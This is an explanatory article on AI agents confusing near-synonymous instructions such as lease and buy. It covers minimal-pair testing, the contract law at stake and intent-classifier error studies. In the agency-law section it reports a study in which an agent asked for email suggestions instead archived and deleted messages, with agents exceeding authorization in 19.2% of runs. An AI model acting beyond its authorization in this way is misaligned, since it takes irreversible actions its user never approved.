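# How AI agents confuse similar instructions that call for different actions

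## The failure and the terms needed to describe it

An AI agent carries out requests made in ordinary language by sending commands to other software, for example to book a flight or change a database entry. Some requests sound nearly alike but call for different commands, such as leasing a car and buying one, or suggesting an edit to a document and making it. An agent that responds to a lease request and a purchase request with the same command can commit its user to a contract the user never asked for.

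### From a sentence to a changed record

Imagine a car dealer whose website has an assistant with two tools, `lease_vehicle` and `purchase_vehicle`. A customer types, "I'd like to lease the blue hatchback, A417, on your standard terms." A417 is the car's stock number.

The assistant processes this sentence with a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage piece by piece. On its own, the model produces only text. When a tool fits the request, that text is a tool call, a structured command with a tool name and arguments (the values the tool needs). Here the call names `lease_vehicle` and gives the stock number A417 and a term of 36 months. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test of tool-using agents under realistic faults, likewise defines an action as a tool name paired with a set of arguments.

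The harness is the software between the model and the dealer's database. It supplies the model's tools, runs its calls and manages permissions. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a request, other code performs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. At the dealer, the harness receives the call, writes a lease contract in the customer's name, marks A417 as taken and returns a line such as "lease created", which the model uses to write its reply. Liu (2026), in the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, treats an agent as a language model inside a harness. The files and databases the agent acts on are separate and make up its environment. A mistake by "the agent" may therefore start in the model or in the harness.

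The model receives only the tool description for `lease_vehicle`, not the code behind it. The tool description consists of the tool's name, an explanation in plain words and a list of arguments. Anthropic's *Define tools* ranks detailed descriptions as the most important factor in performance and recommends at least three or four sentences per tool, covering when to use it and when not to. If a dealer writes "Gets the customer a car" under both names, the model can distinguish the tools only by their names.

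Both of the dealer's tools perform state-changing actions, which alter records, money, files or messages rather than only reading them, as a price lookup would. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, has optional labels for this difference. A tool's provider can mark it as read-only, or mark its changes as destructive or only additive, and a tool without labels is treated as modifying and possibly destructive. These labels would distinguish `lease_vehicle` from a price lookup but not from `purchase_vehicle`, because both tools write a contract and the labels don't cover the difference between using a car for a term and owning it.

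*Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that take spoken requests, distinguishes between producing a tool call, sending it and establishing what happened afterward. The distinction matters when a customer says "I'll buy it, sorry, lease it", because a system that prepares calls while the person is still talking may have the purchase ready before the correction arrives. Even if the system's reply correctly mentions a lease, that doesn't show which contract the database holds.

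### Collapse, and why one wrong call does not prove it

Suppose the customer wrote "lease" and the harness received a call to `purchase_vehicle`. A single call is not enough to identify the cause. The agent might call `purchase_vehicle` whichever verb the customer uses. It might have the two tools swapped, and so would lease to a customer who asked to buy. Another phrase in the conversation, such as an earlier remark about a trade-in, might have caused the error. And since a model's output can vary from run to run, the agent might choose correctly on the next attempt.

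Collapse means taking the same action in response to two instructions that call for different actions. A tester has to see both responses to detect it. The test uses a minimal pair, which is two instructions that differ in one word or phrase and have different correct actions. For example, "I'd like to lease the blue hatchback, A417, on your standard terms" and "I'd like to buy the blue hatchback, A417, on your standard terms" form a minimal pair. The shared words must not hint at either action. Adding "for 36 months" to both instructions would spoil the pair, because an agent could infer a lease from the months without using the verb.

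Changing one verb can change what a model does. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, built 500 pairs of programming requests that differ only in the verb, such as "write" and "discuss". In every pair, the model began a tool call for one verb and a plain-text reply for the other. The researchers kept only pairs in which this switch occurred, so the result doesn't show how often changing the verb has this effect. Whether two sentences form a minimal pair also depends on the tools the agent has. If the dealer's only tool booked a call from a salesperson, "lease" and "buy" would rightly lead to the same action.

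Now let a tester write 100 lease/buy pairs, 200 instructions in all, and run an agent that always buys. It is right on the 100 "buy" instructions and wrong on the 100 "lease" instructions, so its item accuracy is 50%. Its pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which both responses are right, is 0%. Its collapse rate, the share of pairs in which it gave the same action twice, is 100%. Other agents arrive at the same 50% by quite different routes:

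| Agent | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always buys | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Picks a tool at random each time (expected result) | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Handles half the pairs correctly, swaps the two actions in the rest | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Swaps the two actions in every pair | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the agent always makes one of the two calls, it can get both instructions in a pair right, make the same call twice, or swap the calls. Making the same call twice gets exactly one item right, so item accuracy equals pair accuracy plus half the collapse rate. This equation fails once the agent can also ask a question, decline or call another tool. For example, an agent that answers both instructions with a price quote has collapsed the pair without getting either item right. The tester has to count such cases directly from the calls.

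In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović (2023) work out the range of pair accuracy that a given item accuracy allows. With *n* pairs and *a* right items, the number of fully right pairs is at least *a* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most *a*/2, rounded down. For 100 pairs and 100 right items, that allows anything from 0 to 50. They then compare a model's number of fully right pairs with the number expected if the same number of right answers fell at random across the pairs. One model in their example gets 65% of items and 45% of pairs right, which matches or beats 93% of the possible arrangements of its right answers. Another scores higher on both, at 75% and 55%, but matches or beats only 37%. The calculation treats all items as equally hard, which they concede is untrue in practice.

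In their example, each model gets exactly one item right in 40 of its 100 pairs. If the pairs were about lease and buy, with only those two calls possible, both models would have a collapse rate of 40%. The more accurate model would be ahead because it swapped the actions in 5 pairs, compared with 15 for the other model. Pair accuracy alone would suggest that the more accurate model collapses less.

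Ordinary test sets can hide all of this. If 95 of every 100 requests in the dealer's records are purchases, the agent that always buys scores 95% on a sample of them. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem that gaps in a test set let a model score well by following a simple rule. Experts made small edits to test items from ten language datasets, usually changing the right answer, and models scored as much as 25% lower on the edited items. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) applies the rule that both answers in a pair must be right to instructions for language models. In a pilot with 18 hand-written prompts and three models, 36 of 54 outputs fully succeeded, but only 12 of 24 pairs passed on both sides. The pilot is very small, and its pairs are less closely matched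 than minimal pairs.

Gardner and colleagues also note that such items can reveal a fault but cannot prove there is none, because nobody can write down every nearby wording. An agent that gets full marks on 100 lease/buy pairs may still treat "take over the lease" and "buy out the lease" as the same instruction.

### Paraphrases should leave the action alone

A paraphrase is a rewording that leaves the correct action unchanged. For example, "I'd like to purchase A417" should produce the same call as "I'd like to buy A417". Paraphrases test whether an agent acts consistently when only the wording changes, while minimal pairs test whether it notices that a small change in wording calls for a different action. An agent can be perfect on one test and very poor on the other. One that always buys, for instance, is consistent across paraphrases but can't tell the two instructions in a minimal pair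 apart.

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures the two abilities separately in programs that score how well a caption fits a picture. One measure is the average change in score when a caption is reworded without changing its meaning, which should ideally be zero. The other is how often the true caption outscores a version with a different object, color or number, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Agent tests need to separate the two abilities as well. Zhou and colleagues found that typos and paraphrases, in requests or in tool descriptions, cut accuracy by less than 5% across 21 models. This is evidence of steadiness, but it doesn't measure collapse, because the correct call never changed.

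Someone also has to decide which rewordings count as paraphrases. For *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators judged 328 rewordings of agent instructions. By majority vote, they accepted 324 as leaving the task unchanged, but they were unanimous on only 289, so at least one annotator objected to about one rewording in eight. Near-synonyms, which are interchangeable in some contexts but not in others, make this decision harder. "I'll take it" means "I'll buy it" at a shop counter, but at a dealer that also leases, it could mean buying or leasing.

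### Other routes to the wrong contract

A customer who wanted a lease finds a purchase contract on file. Collapse is one possible cause, but there are others, and they need different remedies.

The customer may have written "lease", in which case the request was clear and the agent ignored the word. Minimal pairs can show whether the agent regularly makes this error. The fix is then to change the model's training or the tool descriptions, or to add a check that compares the call with the request. Asking the customer which contract they meant would not help, since they have already said.

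By contrast, the customer who wrote "get me the car" gave an underspecified instruction, one that leaves the action, its object or its limits open. The sentence does not contain the choice between leasing and buying, however closely the agent reads it. It calls for a clarification, a question about what the customer means before the agent has settled on an action. Agents do not reliably ask. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a weather tool that requires a location. If a user asks only "What's the weather?", a model may fill in "New York, NY". The company describes its Opus models as much more likely to notice the missing information than its Sonnet models, which may ask or may guess. The location is at least a required field, but when lease and purchase are separate tools, no field corresponds to the customer's choice between them. Either call is complete without it,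 so the harness has no error to flag.

One customer wrote "buy" but wanted to drive the car for three years and hand it back. The agent did as instructed, so its call would pass a minimal-pair test. A confirmation, which is a request to approve a specific action that the agent has already chosen, might catch the mistake. It has to say that the customer will own the car and owe its full price, because "Confirm purchase?" only repeats the customer's wrong word.

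In all of these histories, the log contains the same call to `purchase_vehicle`. An investigator needs the original wording to tell whether the agent ignored a word or the request left the choice of action open, and needs the customer's account to find out whether the customer chose the wrong word.

A call can also be wrong when its action is right. An agent that leases car A471 to a customer who named A417 has acted on the wrong object. One that enters 36 months for a customer who asked for 24 has filled in a wrong argument. Neither error is collapse, because the agent still chose the right action, a lease, so a score for collapse should exclude both.

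Logs do not always distinguish these errors. To reduce the number of similar tools, Anthropic advises developers to merge related operations into one tool with an `action` argument. If the dealer had one tool for both contracts, a purchase in place of a lease would appear in the log as a wrong argument. However, Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that a dedicated tool gives the harness a specific place to hold a hard-to-reverse action for the user's approval. The customer gets the same unwanted contract under either design, so a tester should compare actions regardless of tool names.

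Comparing the call with what the model wrote just before it also helps locate the error. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) uses one label when a model announces one tool and calls another, and a separate label when it calls the announced tool with different values. If the dealer's model writes "I'll set up the lease" and then calls `purchase_vehicle`, it picked up the verb correctly and made the error afterward.

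An agent can get an argument wrong because it has chosen the wrong tool. If it calls `purchase_vehicle` for a lease, there is no field for the lease term, and someone reading the log quickly may conclude that the agent is careless with details. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) traced failed calls back to the earliest step that went wrong, then tested remedies on one model, GPT-5.4 mini. On 30 tasks with indirect, incomplete or confusing requests, many apparent argument errors had begun with the choice of tool. Instructing the model to reason step by step about the arguments did not change its score of 21 out of 30. On 30 tasks with obscured tool names or descriptions, adding explicit aliases beside the names raised the score from 21 to 30. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a dealer who finds lease terms missing from the log should first check which tool the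 agent called.

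## What the choice of word changes in law, money and permission

A customer who buys the hatchback A417 becomes its owner, while one who leases it pays for the right to possess and use it for a term. The dealer, or a finance company that takes over the contract, owns the car during the lease. An agent that calls `purchase_vehicle` instead of `lease_vehicle` therefore changes who bears the car's loss of value and how the arrangement ends.

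Suppose A417 costs $30,000 and both sides expect it to be worth $18,000 after three years. A buyer bears the whole fall in value, so if the car is worth only $15,000 by then, the buyer has lost $15,000. In the usual consumer lease, the monthly payments cover the expected fall of $12,000 plus a finance charge, and the customer hands the car back at the end. The dealer bears the unexpected $3,000 loss. Some leases shift that risk to the customer, who has to make up any shortfall when the dealer resells the car.

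A lease ends when the term runs out and the customer returns the car. Ending it early usually costs extra. A purchase has no end date, and a buyer who took out a loan still owes the balance even if they no longer want the car. Someone who planned to return A417 after three years but finds that they own it has to sell it themselves, for whatever price they can get then.

### When a contract called a lease is a sale

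A contract titled "Lease Agreement" may not legally be a lease, as ELFA, a trade association for equipment finance, points out. ELFA refers its readers to section 1-203 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model body of commercial law that US states enact, sometimes with changes. New York's version of the section, *Lease Distinguished From Security Interest* (New York State Senate, 2014), separates a true lease from a security interest, which is a creditor's claim on property that backs a debt. If a so-called car lease creates a security interest, the customer is in substance a buyer who owes money, and the dealer is a lender with a claim on the car.

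A contract in the form of a lease always creates a security interest if the customer owes the payments for the whole term, has no right to terminate, and at least one of these conditions holds:

- The original term is at least as long as the car's remaining economic life.
- The customer must renew for the rest of that life or must become the owner.
- The customer may renew for the rest of that life for nothing or for a nominal sum.
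- The customer may become the owner for nothing or for a nominal sum.

If the dealer's "standard terms" require 36 payments, forbid early termination and then let the customer keep the car for $1, the fourth condition holds and the customer has bought A417 on credit. If the customer must instead pay the car's market value on the day they use the option, the price is not nominal, and the option alone does not make the contract a sale.

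Between those extremes, a price is nominal if it is less than what the customer could expect to spend on performing the lease without using the option. Suppose returning the car would cost the customer $600 in transport and repairs, and keeping it would cost $400. The $400 is nominal because a sensible customer would not pay $600 to return a car they could keep for less. The estimate is based on the facts at signing, so a later jump in used-car prices does not change the answer.

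Several features that look like ownership do not by themselves turn a lease into a sale. The present value of the payments may equal the car's full market value. The customer may pay for tax, insurance and maintenance, or may bear the risk of loss, meaning the risk that the car is stolen or destroyed. If a contract meets none of the four conditions, whether it is a lease or a sale still depends on the facts of the case.

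According to ELFA, whether a contract is legally a lease determines ownership, the dealer's remedies, how the contract is treated in bankruptcy and whether the dealer needs to file a public notice of its claim. Tax and accounting rules use separate tests, so a contract can be a lease for one purpose and not for another. Matching a verb to a tool name is therefore not enough. If a customer says "lease" because they want to return the car, an agent could correctly choose `lease_vehicle` and still give them a contract that legally makes them the buyer, and a minimal-pair test would mark the call as correct.

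### "Buy" on a button, a license in the terms

With digital goods, the mismatch often runs the other way, and a customer who clicks "buy" gets less than ownership. *Selling Digital Goods in California* (Collins, 2026) describes people who "buy" a film, an ebook or a game and later learn that they hold a license, which lets them use the product under restrictions and which the seller can revoke. California's legislature responded with AB 2426, in force since January 1, 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2426 (Irwin)* (2024) treats it as a rule against false advertising.

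The enacted section, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), covers "buy", "purchase" and any other term that a reasonable person would take to confer unrestricted ownership. It also covers digital goods offered alongside a time-limited rental. A seller may make such an offer only if it does one of two things. It can have the purchaser acknowledge, at each transaction, that they are receiving a license, along with a complete list of its restrictions and, where it applies, the fact that the seller may withdraw access after losing its own rights. Or it can state clearly and conspicuously before each transaction that "buying" means licensing, with a link to the full terms. The acknowledgment or statement must be separate from the other terms of the deal. The rule exempts subscriptions, free goods and goods that the seller cannot take back, such as a file the customer can download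 permanently and use offline.

Private lawsuits have followed. In *Reingold v. Amazon.com Services LLC*, Lisa Reingold alleges that Amazon's "buy" option for films and television programs on Prime Video breaks the California rule. Collins reports another proposed class action, against the game retailer GameStop. MediaPost's *Prime Video Consumers Can Proceed With Claims Over 'Buy' Button* covers a separate case that began in 2020, in which a federal judge in Seattle let claims over the Prime Video button proceed under three states' consumer protection laws. The judge held that the allegations, if proven, could show that Amazon materially misled consumers, but did not decide whether it had.

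An AI agent complicates this protection, which is designed for a person looking at a screen. The California section defines "clear and conspicuous" by the type size, font, color and symbols that set words off from their surroundings. An agent that reads only a page's text may miss that emphasis, and it can click the acknowledgment without showing it to the user. The section does not address whether a click by the user's software is an acknowledgment "from the purchaser". A user who says "buy the film" and wants to keep it may end up with a revocable license even though the agent chose "buy" over "rent", as instructed.

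### Other pairs

Similar wordings can lead to different results outside contracts too. The table gives the usual meaning of each pair, but a shop's terms, a broker's rules, a program's settings or a hospital's procedures can change the details.

| Pair | What the first does | What the second does | Consequence of confusing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return / exchange | Sends the goods back for money | Replaces the goods | The customer gets another item instead of money, or money instead of an item they need |
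| Pause / cancel a subscription | Stops it for a time | Ends it | Charges resume unexpectedly, or the customer has to sign up again, perhaps at a higher price |
| Void / refund a card payment | Cancels the payment before it settles | Sends money back after it settles | A void fails if the payment has settled; an unnecessary refund makes the customer wait |
| Stop order / stop-limit order | Becomes an order to trade at the market price once a trigger price is reached | Becomes an order to trade only at a set price or better | The investor trades at a bad price, or does not trade at all |
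| Archive / delete | Moves the item out of the way and keeps it | Removes it, sometimes after a recovery period | The user loses a record they wanted, or keeps data they meant to remove |
| View / edit access | Lets someone read a file | Lets them change it | A reader can alter the file, or a colleague cannot do their work |
| Hold / discontinue a medicine | Suspends doses, with a decision about resuming to follow | Ends the treatment | The patient goes without a needed drug, or resumes one that the doctor meant to stop |

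Adding the word "limit" to a stop order can reverse the outcome. Suppose an investor holds shares priced at $50 and wants to sell if they fall to $45. Bad news arrives overnight, and the shares open at $38. A stop order sells them at about $38. A stop-limit order with a limit of $44 does not sell at that price. The investor still holds the shares if they then fall to $20, but does better than with the stop order if they recover to $48. Neither order is safer in general, so an agent cannot protect the user by always picking the same one.

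### Putting a price on the wrong contract

Mistakes within a pair can also differ in cost. For the car dealer, suppose it costs $4,000 to undo a purchase when the customer asked to lease, and $2,000 to undo a lease when the customer asked to buy. These invented figures cover the whole expense of correcting the mistake, such as fees, payments made in the meantime and the lower price of a car that has already had an owner, but not the price of the car itself.

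With these figures, equally accurate agents can lose different amounts of money. On 100 lease/buy pairs, an agent that always buys gets half of the instructions right and makes 100 mistaken purchases, which cost $400,000. One that always leases also gets half right, but its 100 mistaken leases cost $200,000. One that picks at random gets about half right and makes about 50 mistakes of each kind, for an expected cost of $300,000.

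The total damage also depends on the mix of requests. If 95 of 100 customers want to buy and five want to lease, an agent that always buys causes $20,000 of damage, and one that always leases causes $190,000. Buying for a customer who wanted a lease is the more expensive mistake, at $4,000 each time, but the dealer has less reason to worry about its total cost because it affects only five customers.

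### What an instruction permits

Courts have long dealt with people who act for others and exceed their instructions. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US common law on the subject, describes agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority for an act if, when acting, they reasonably believe from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants it done.

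Suppose the customer sends a human assistant to the dealer with the instruction "Lease the blue hatchback." Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024), a teaching text, reproduces the Restatement's rule for interpreting such instructions. If the assistant knows what the customer means, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the assistant must read the words as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context. "Lease" therefore does not authorize a purchase unless the assistant knows that this customer uses the word for any deal with monthly payments. The meaning of "Get me the car" depends much more on context. If the assistant knows that the customer has only leased cars for the past ten years, signing a lease is easier to defend than signing a purchase.

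Authority also covers steps that are necessary or incidental to the task. In Open Casebook's example, a person told to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf but not a gaming system. Cost alone does not set the limit. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an employer who gives an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and wants it delivered 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier although others charge $100 and $75. They conclude that the assistant probably had authority, since the matter was urgent and the employer had not said how to send the document. By the same reasoning, an assistant told to lease a car could sign the routine lease forms but could not buy the car, because buying it is not a step toward leasing it.

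One of the Restatement's illustrations, which Open Casebook sets as an exercise, shows how an authorized act can have a second, unauthorized effect. A photographer authorizes a manager, Anne, to endorse and deposit checks from publishers. Anne understands that this does not extend to other binding agreements. She then endorses a check with a printed notice on the back that endorsement releases all claims against the publisher. Under the rule, she had actual authority to deposit the money but not to release the claims, because she did not believe the photographer wanted her to release them. An AI agent that clicks "accept" to complete an order can make the same kind of mistake, since the button may also accept terms the user never mentioned.

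An act without actual authority can still bind the principal if there is apparent authority, which exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal because of something the principal said or did. If the customer had told the dealer, "My assistant handles all my car deals," the dealer could hold the customer to the purchase. But if the customer had written, "She is coming to sign a lease," the dealer could not reasonably believe that she had authority to buy. Desai and Riedl explain that without this protection for third parties, principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the bad ones, and nobody could safely deal with an agent.

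An AI agent can exceed its authority without doing damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes the list but also archives several threads and deletes some messages. Emily loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of test runs.

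Software does not fully fit this body of law, however. Desai and Riedl argue that AI agents are tools. A program cannot consent to a relationship, and the threat of liability does not deter it. This difference affects who bears the $4,000. A human assistant who buys instead of leasing may have to compensate the customer, or may become liable on the contract. A program has no money and cannot be a party to the contract, so the loss stays with the customer unless the dealer or the program's supplier has to bear it. Suppliers will probably try to avoid that, and Desai and Riedl expect suppliers' terms of service to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms commonly do.

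### Contracts made by software

*Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which has rules for deals in which no person reviews the final step. The act's "electronic agent" is an automated tool, not an agent in the Restatement's sense. Under section 14, two such tools can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. A tool and a person can also form one. In their comments, the drafters treat what a person's electronic agent does as that person's own act, so a customer cannot escape a purchase merely by pointing out that software placed the order.

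Section 10's main protection for individuals covers errors they make in dealing with someone else's electronic agent. The West Virginia Legislature has enacted it in *Effect of change or error*. A person can avoid the effect of an error if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. On learning of the error, they must also promptly notify the other side, return what they received or follow reasonable instructions about it, and not have used or benefited from it. The parties cannot contract out of this protection.

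How far this helps depends on who made the mistake and whose software was involved. Suppose a customer types "buy" to the dealer's own assistant when they meant "lease". Section 10 can apply because the individual made the error and the electronic agent belongs to the other side. If the assistant displays the terms and asks for approval before writing the contract, the customer has had a chance to correct the error and loses this protection. The comments describe a screen that sets out all the information the person first approved, so a bare "Confirm purchase?" might not be enough. Driving A417 for a week would also defeat the claim, because the customer would have used the car. According to the comments, a person also cannot properly return something that has changed in value since they received it, which is a hard condition to meet with a new car.

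If the customer types "lease" and the dealer's assistant writes a purchase contract, the protection for individual errors does not fit, because the customer made no error. The customer can argue more simply that they offered to lease and never agreed to buy, and their original message is the best evidence. Desai and Riedl recount that Air Canada was held liable after its customer-service software promised a price that the airline did not want to offer. The case suggests that a business cannot count on escaping responsibility for its own system.

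The hardest case is a customer who tells their own AI agent to lease A417, but the agent sends the dealer an order to buy. The drafters' comments limit the protection to errors by individuals and treat an electronic agent's error as a system error. A different part of section 10 can help if both sides had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as the dealer sending every order back for approval before acting on it. The customer may avoid the contract if their side followed the procedure, the dealer skipped it, and it would have revealed the mistake.

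That route may have another obstacle, because section 10 covers changes and errors in a transmission between the parties. The dealer could reply that the purchase order arrived exactly as the agent sent it. But in one of the comments' examples of a change, a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own system changes the number to 1,000. An agent that turns "lease" into "buy" does something similar.

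Without an agreed procedure, the customer has to rely on the parties' contract and the general law of mistake. If only one side was mistaken, that side usually has to show that it did not bear the risk of the mistake, and that either the other side had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A customer who chose the agent and let it place orders will find it hard to show that they did not bear the risk. It is also hard to show that the seller had reason to know, because an order to buy a car at its advertised price looks like any other order.

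### An action the user did not expect

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law has a more direct rule for this situation in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, adopted in 2024 and published with a guide by UNCITRAL (2025). The model law is a template that binds no one until a state enacts it. Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action an automated system's output is, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, so a purchase ordered by the customer's agent counts as the customer's. An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny that attribution.

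Article 8 then provides an exception, though UNCITRAL made it optional because some members considered a special rule unnecessary or even undesirable. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the dealer may not rely on the order if the customer could not reasonably have expected the action and the dealer knew, or should have known, that the customer did not expect it. Unlike the US protection for individuals, the article covers errors by a party's own system, including surprising results from a system that works as designed. It leaves a person's own typing errors to other rules.

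The first condition depends on what a reasonable user could have expected, not on what this customer had in mind. The guide says that information about the system may be a factor, but that a user may not understand it. A customer whose supplier had warned that the agent sometimes confuses leases with purchases would have a weaker case than one who had no warning. Better public evidence about these errors could therefore make an individual user's defense harder.

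A confusion between near-synonyms is less likely to meet the second condition. If an agent offers $3 million for a $30,000 car, the dealer has good reason to suspect an error. If it orders the car at $30,000 when its user wanted a lease, nothing in the order looks wrong, and the dealer would need some other clue, such as an earlier message from the customer asking about lease terms. Article 8 therefore fits absurd orders better than plausible ones, and confusing two similar words nearly always produces a plausible order.

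The European Law Institute adopted principles and model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could include in their own contracts, but the institute has not yet approved them.

Desai and Riedl are more optimistic about existing commerce. They argue that an AI agent cannot buy anything without the seller's cooperation, and that the software interfaces sellers use to take orders restrict what it can do. Card companies and online marketplaces also protect buyers. Those protections help when a seller disappears or sends the wrong goods, but they are less suited to a mistaken purchase, because the seller delivers exactly what the agent ordered. The interface does not prevent the mistake either, since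 the dealer accepts both purchases and leases. Desai and Riedl themselves say that how to handle erroneous purchases is an old problem, and they cite a 2025 *Washington Post* article in which OpenAI's agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

However, their comparison of software with human agents suggests a remedy. A software agent can state the exact limits of its authority to a third party, and a seller can require it to do so. If the customer's agent had to attach "lease only, up to 36 months" to every message, an order to buy A417 would contradict those limits, and the dealer's system could reject it automatically. If the dealer accepted the order anyway, it could hardly claim that it had no reason to know of the mistake.

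## What studies of semantic parsers and intent classifiers found

An agent that buys a car when its user said "lease" has failed at a task that researchers studied long before language models could call tools. They built semantic parsers, which translate a sentence into a formal command or query, and intent classifiers, which assign it an intent label, a category of request such as "play music". Researchers have sorted both programs' errors into types, but few of their counts separate errors caused by near-synonyms from other errors.

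### From a sentence to a command or a label

*Bootstrapping Multilingual Semantic Parsers using Large Language Models* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Wake me up by 5 am". The parser first chooses an intent from a fixed list, here CREATE_ALARM, although the sentence doesn't contain the word "alarm". It then copies details from the sentence into slots, here "5 am" into DATE_TIME. The output is `[IN:CREATE_ALARM [SL:DATE_TIME 5 am]]`, where IN marks the intent and SL marks a slot. Other software can run this command, much as a harness runs a tool call.

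An intent classifier does only the first half of this work. For example, it has to map "Set an alarm for 7am" to the label `alarm_set` (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026, *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*). The classifier in *Template-based Approach to Zero-shot Intent Recognition* (Lamanov, Burnyshev and colleagues, 2022) pairs the sentence with each label in turn, estimates the probability that the two match, and outputs the label with the highest probability. Ganesh and colleagues instead gave language models the sentence and a list of all the labels, and told them to reply with one label.

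An intent classifier outputs a single label, even when another label was almost as probable. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023) describes a bank customer who asks to talk to an assistant about a retirement account. The correct label is "agent", but a classifier might well give "retirement account" a similar probability. If a car dealer's classifier gives "purchase" a probability of 0.50 and "lease" 0.48, it outputs "purchase", just as it would if "purchase" had a probability of 0.99. Software that receives only the label can't distinguish these two cases.

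Tool calling involves both tasks. Choosing between `lease_vehicle` and `purchase_vehicle` is intent classification, and entering the stock number and the term is slot filling. In the minimal pair about A417, the two correct parses have the same stock number and differ only in intent.

### What the error counts include

Awasthi and colleagues sorted the mistakes of a parser they had trained on MTOP, a dataset of digital assistant requests that covers 117 intents and six languages. The shares below cover five of those languages.

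| Type of error | Share of errors | Example sentence | What the parser got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong slot value | 41.1% | "Set an alarm for 5 pm tomorrow" | Copied "for 5 pm" instead of "5 pm" |
| Wrong intent | 19.5% | "What can I do today" | Looked for news instead of events |
| Missing slot | 15.1% | "Play Justin Timberlake's newest single" | Left out the artist |
| Extra slot | 14.4% | "play music on the speaker" | Treated "speaker" as a type of music |
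| Confused slots | 9.9% | "audio call wedding planner please" | Treated a group as a single contact |

Of 300 wrong slot values that were inspected, about half had only trivial differences, like the extra "for", which should not change what the command does. Without those, wrong intents would make up about a quarter of the errors. The parser got about 74% of the non-English test sentences exactly right, so it chose a wrong intent for only about one sentence in 20.

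The 19.5% figure covers every kind of wrong intent. In the example, the parser failed to identify the topic of a vague question, "What can I do today". This was not a confusion of near-synonyms, because no word in the question means both "news" and "events".

*A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (Funakura, Kim and Mineshima, 2025) used a stricter check. Its parsers translated sentences such as "Three boys are jumping in the leaves" into logical formulas, and a theorem prover, a program that checks whether one statement follows from another, tested whether each formula was equivalent to the correct one. The best parser, a fine-tuned version of the language model T5-Base, produced 771 formulas that were grammatical but failed this test. GPT-4o then classified each of these by its most serious fault, using 11 labels.

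Two kinds of error made up 81.8% of the total. The more common, at 48.9%, was a wrong number of quantifiers, the parts of a formula that say some thing or event exists. One formula, for instance, treated playing and waiting as a single event. The other 32.9% were wrong predicate names, meaning wrong words for a property or an action. Writing "purchase" for "lease" would be this kind of error, but the example Funakura and colleagues give is "loud" in place of "loudly", two forms of the same word. The 32.9% therefore doesn't measure how often parsers confuse near-synonyms, and the quantifier errors don't involve near-synonyms at all.

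Their comparison of scoring methods is more useful here. A common method gives partial credit for each matching piece of a formula. By that measure T5-Base scored 0.880, but only 68.9% of its formulas were equivalent to the correct ones. GPT-5, given five examples and minimal reasoning, scored 0.803 and got 51.4% right. Partial credit is a poor way to score the lease/buy pair, because a command to buy A417 with the right customer and date matches nearly every piece of the command to lease it.

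Lamanov and colleagues found that their classifier tended to confuse labels that had similar meanings or shared a word, such as `play_media` and `play_song`, `find_home_by_area` and `search_house`, or `get_train_tickets` and `find_trains`. They don't say how often each confusion occurred. The consequences of these errors would vary a great deal. A user who gets `search_house` instead of `find_home_by_area` may see the same list of homes, but someone who only wanted to look up trains could end up with tickets.

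They also trained the classifier to reject wrong labels that closely resembled the right one, instead of random ones. On one dataset, this raised accuracy on labels the classifier had not seen in training from 68.7% to 74.1%. On another, with 150 labels, it lowered accuracy from 63.9% to 59.0%. These results suggest that training on close alternatives, an obvious remedy for collapse, can also lower accuracy.

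In the most recent count, Ganesh and colleagues tested 41 language models with freely available weights on 500 requests from MASSIVE, a collection of voice-assistant requests with 60 intent labels. Labeling a "play music" request as "music query" was the most common error for 21 of the models and among the three most common for 26. The models came from many developers and varied widely in size, so a flaw in one model's training is unlikely to be the cause. Ganesh and colleagues suspect the labels. The prompt listed only the labels' names without explaining them, and a request to hear a song could reasonably pass for a query about music.

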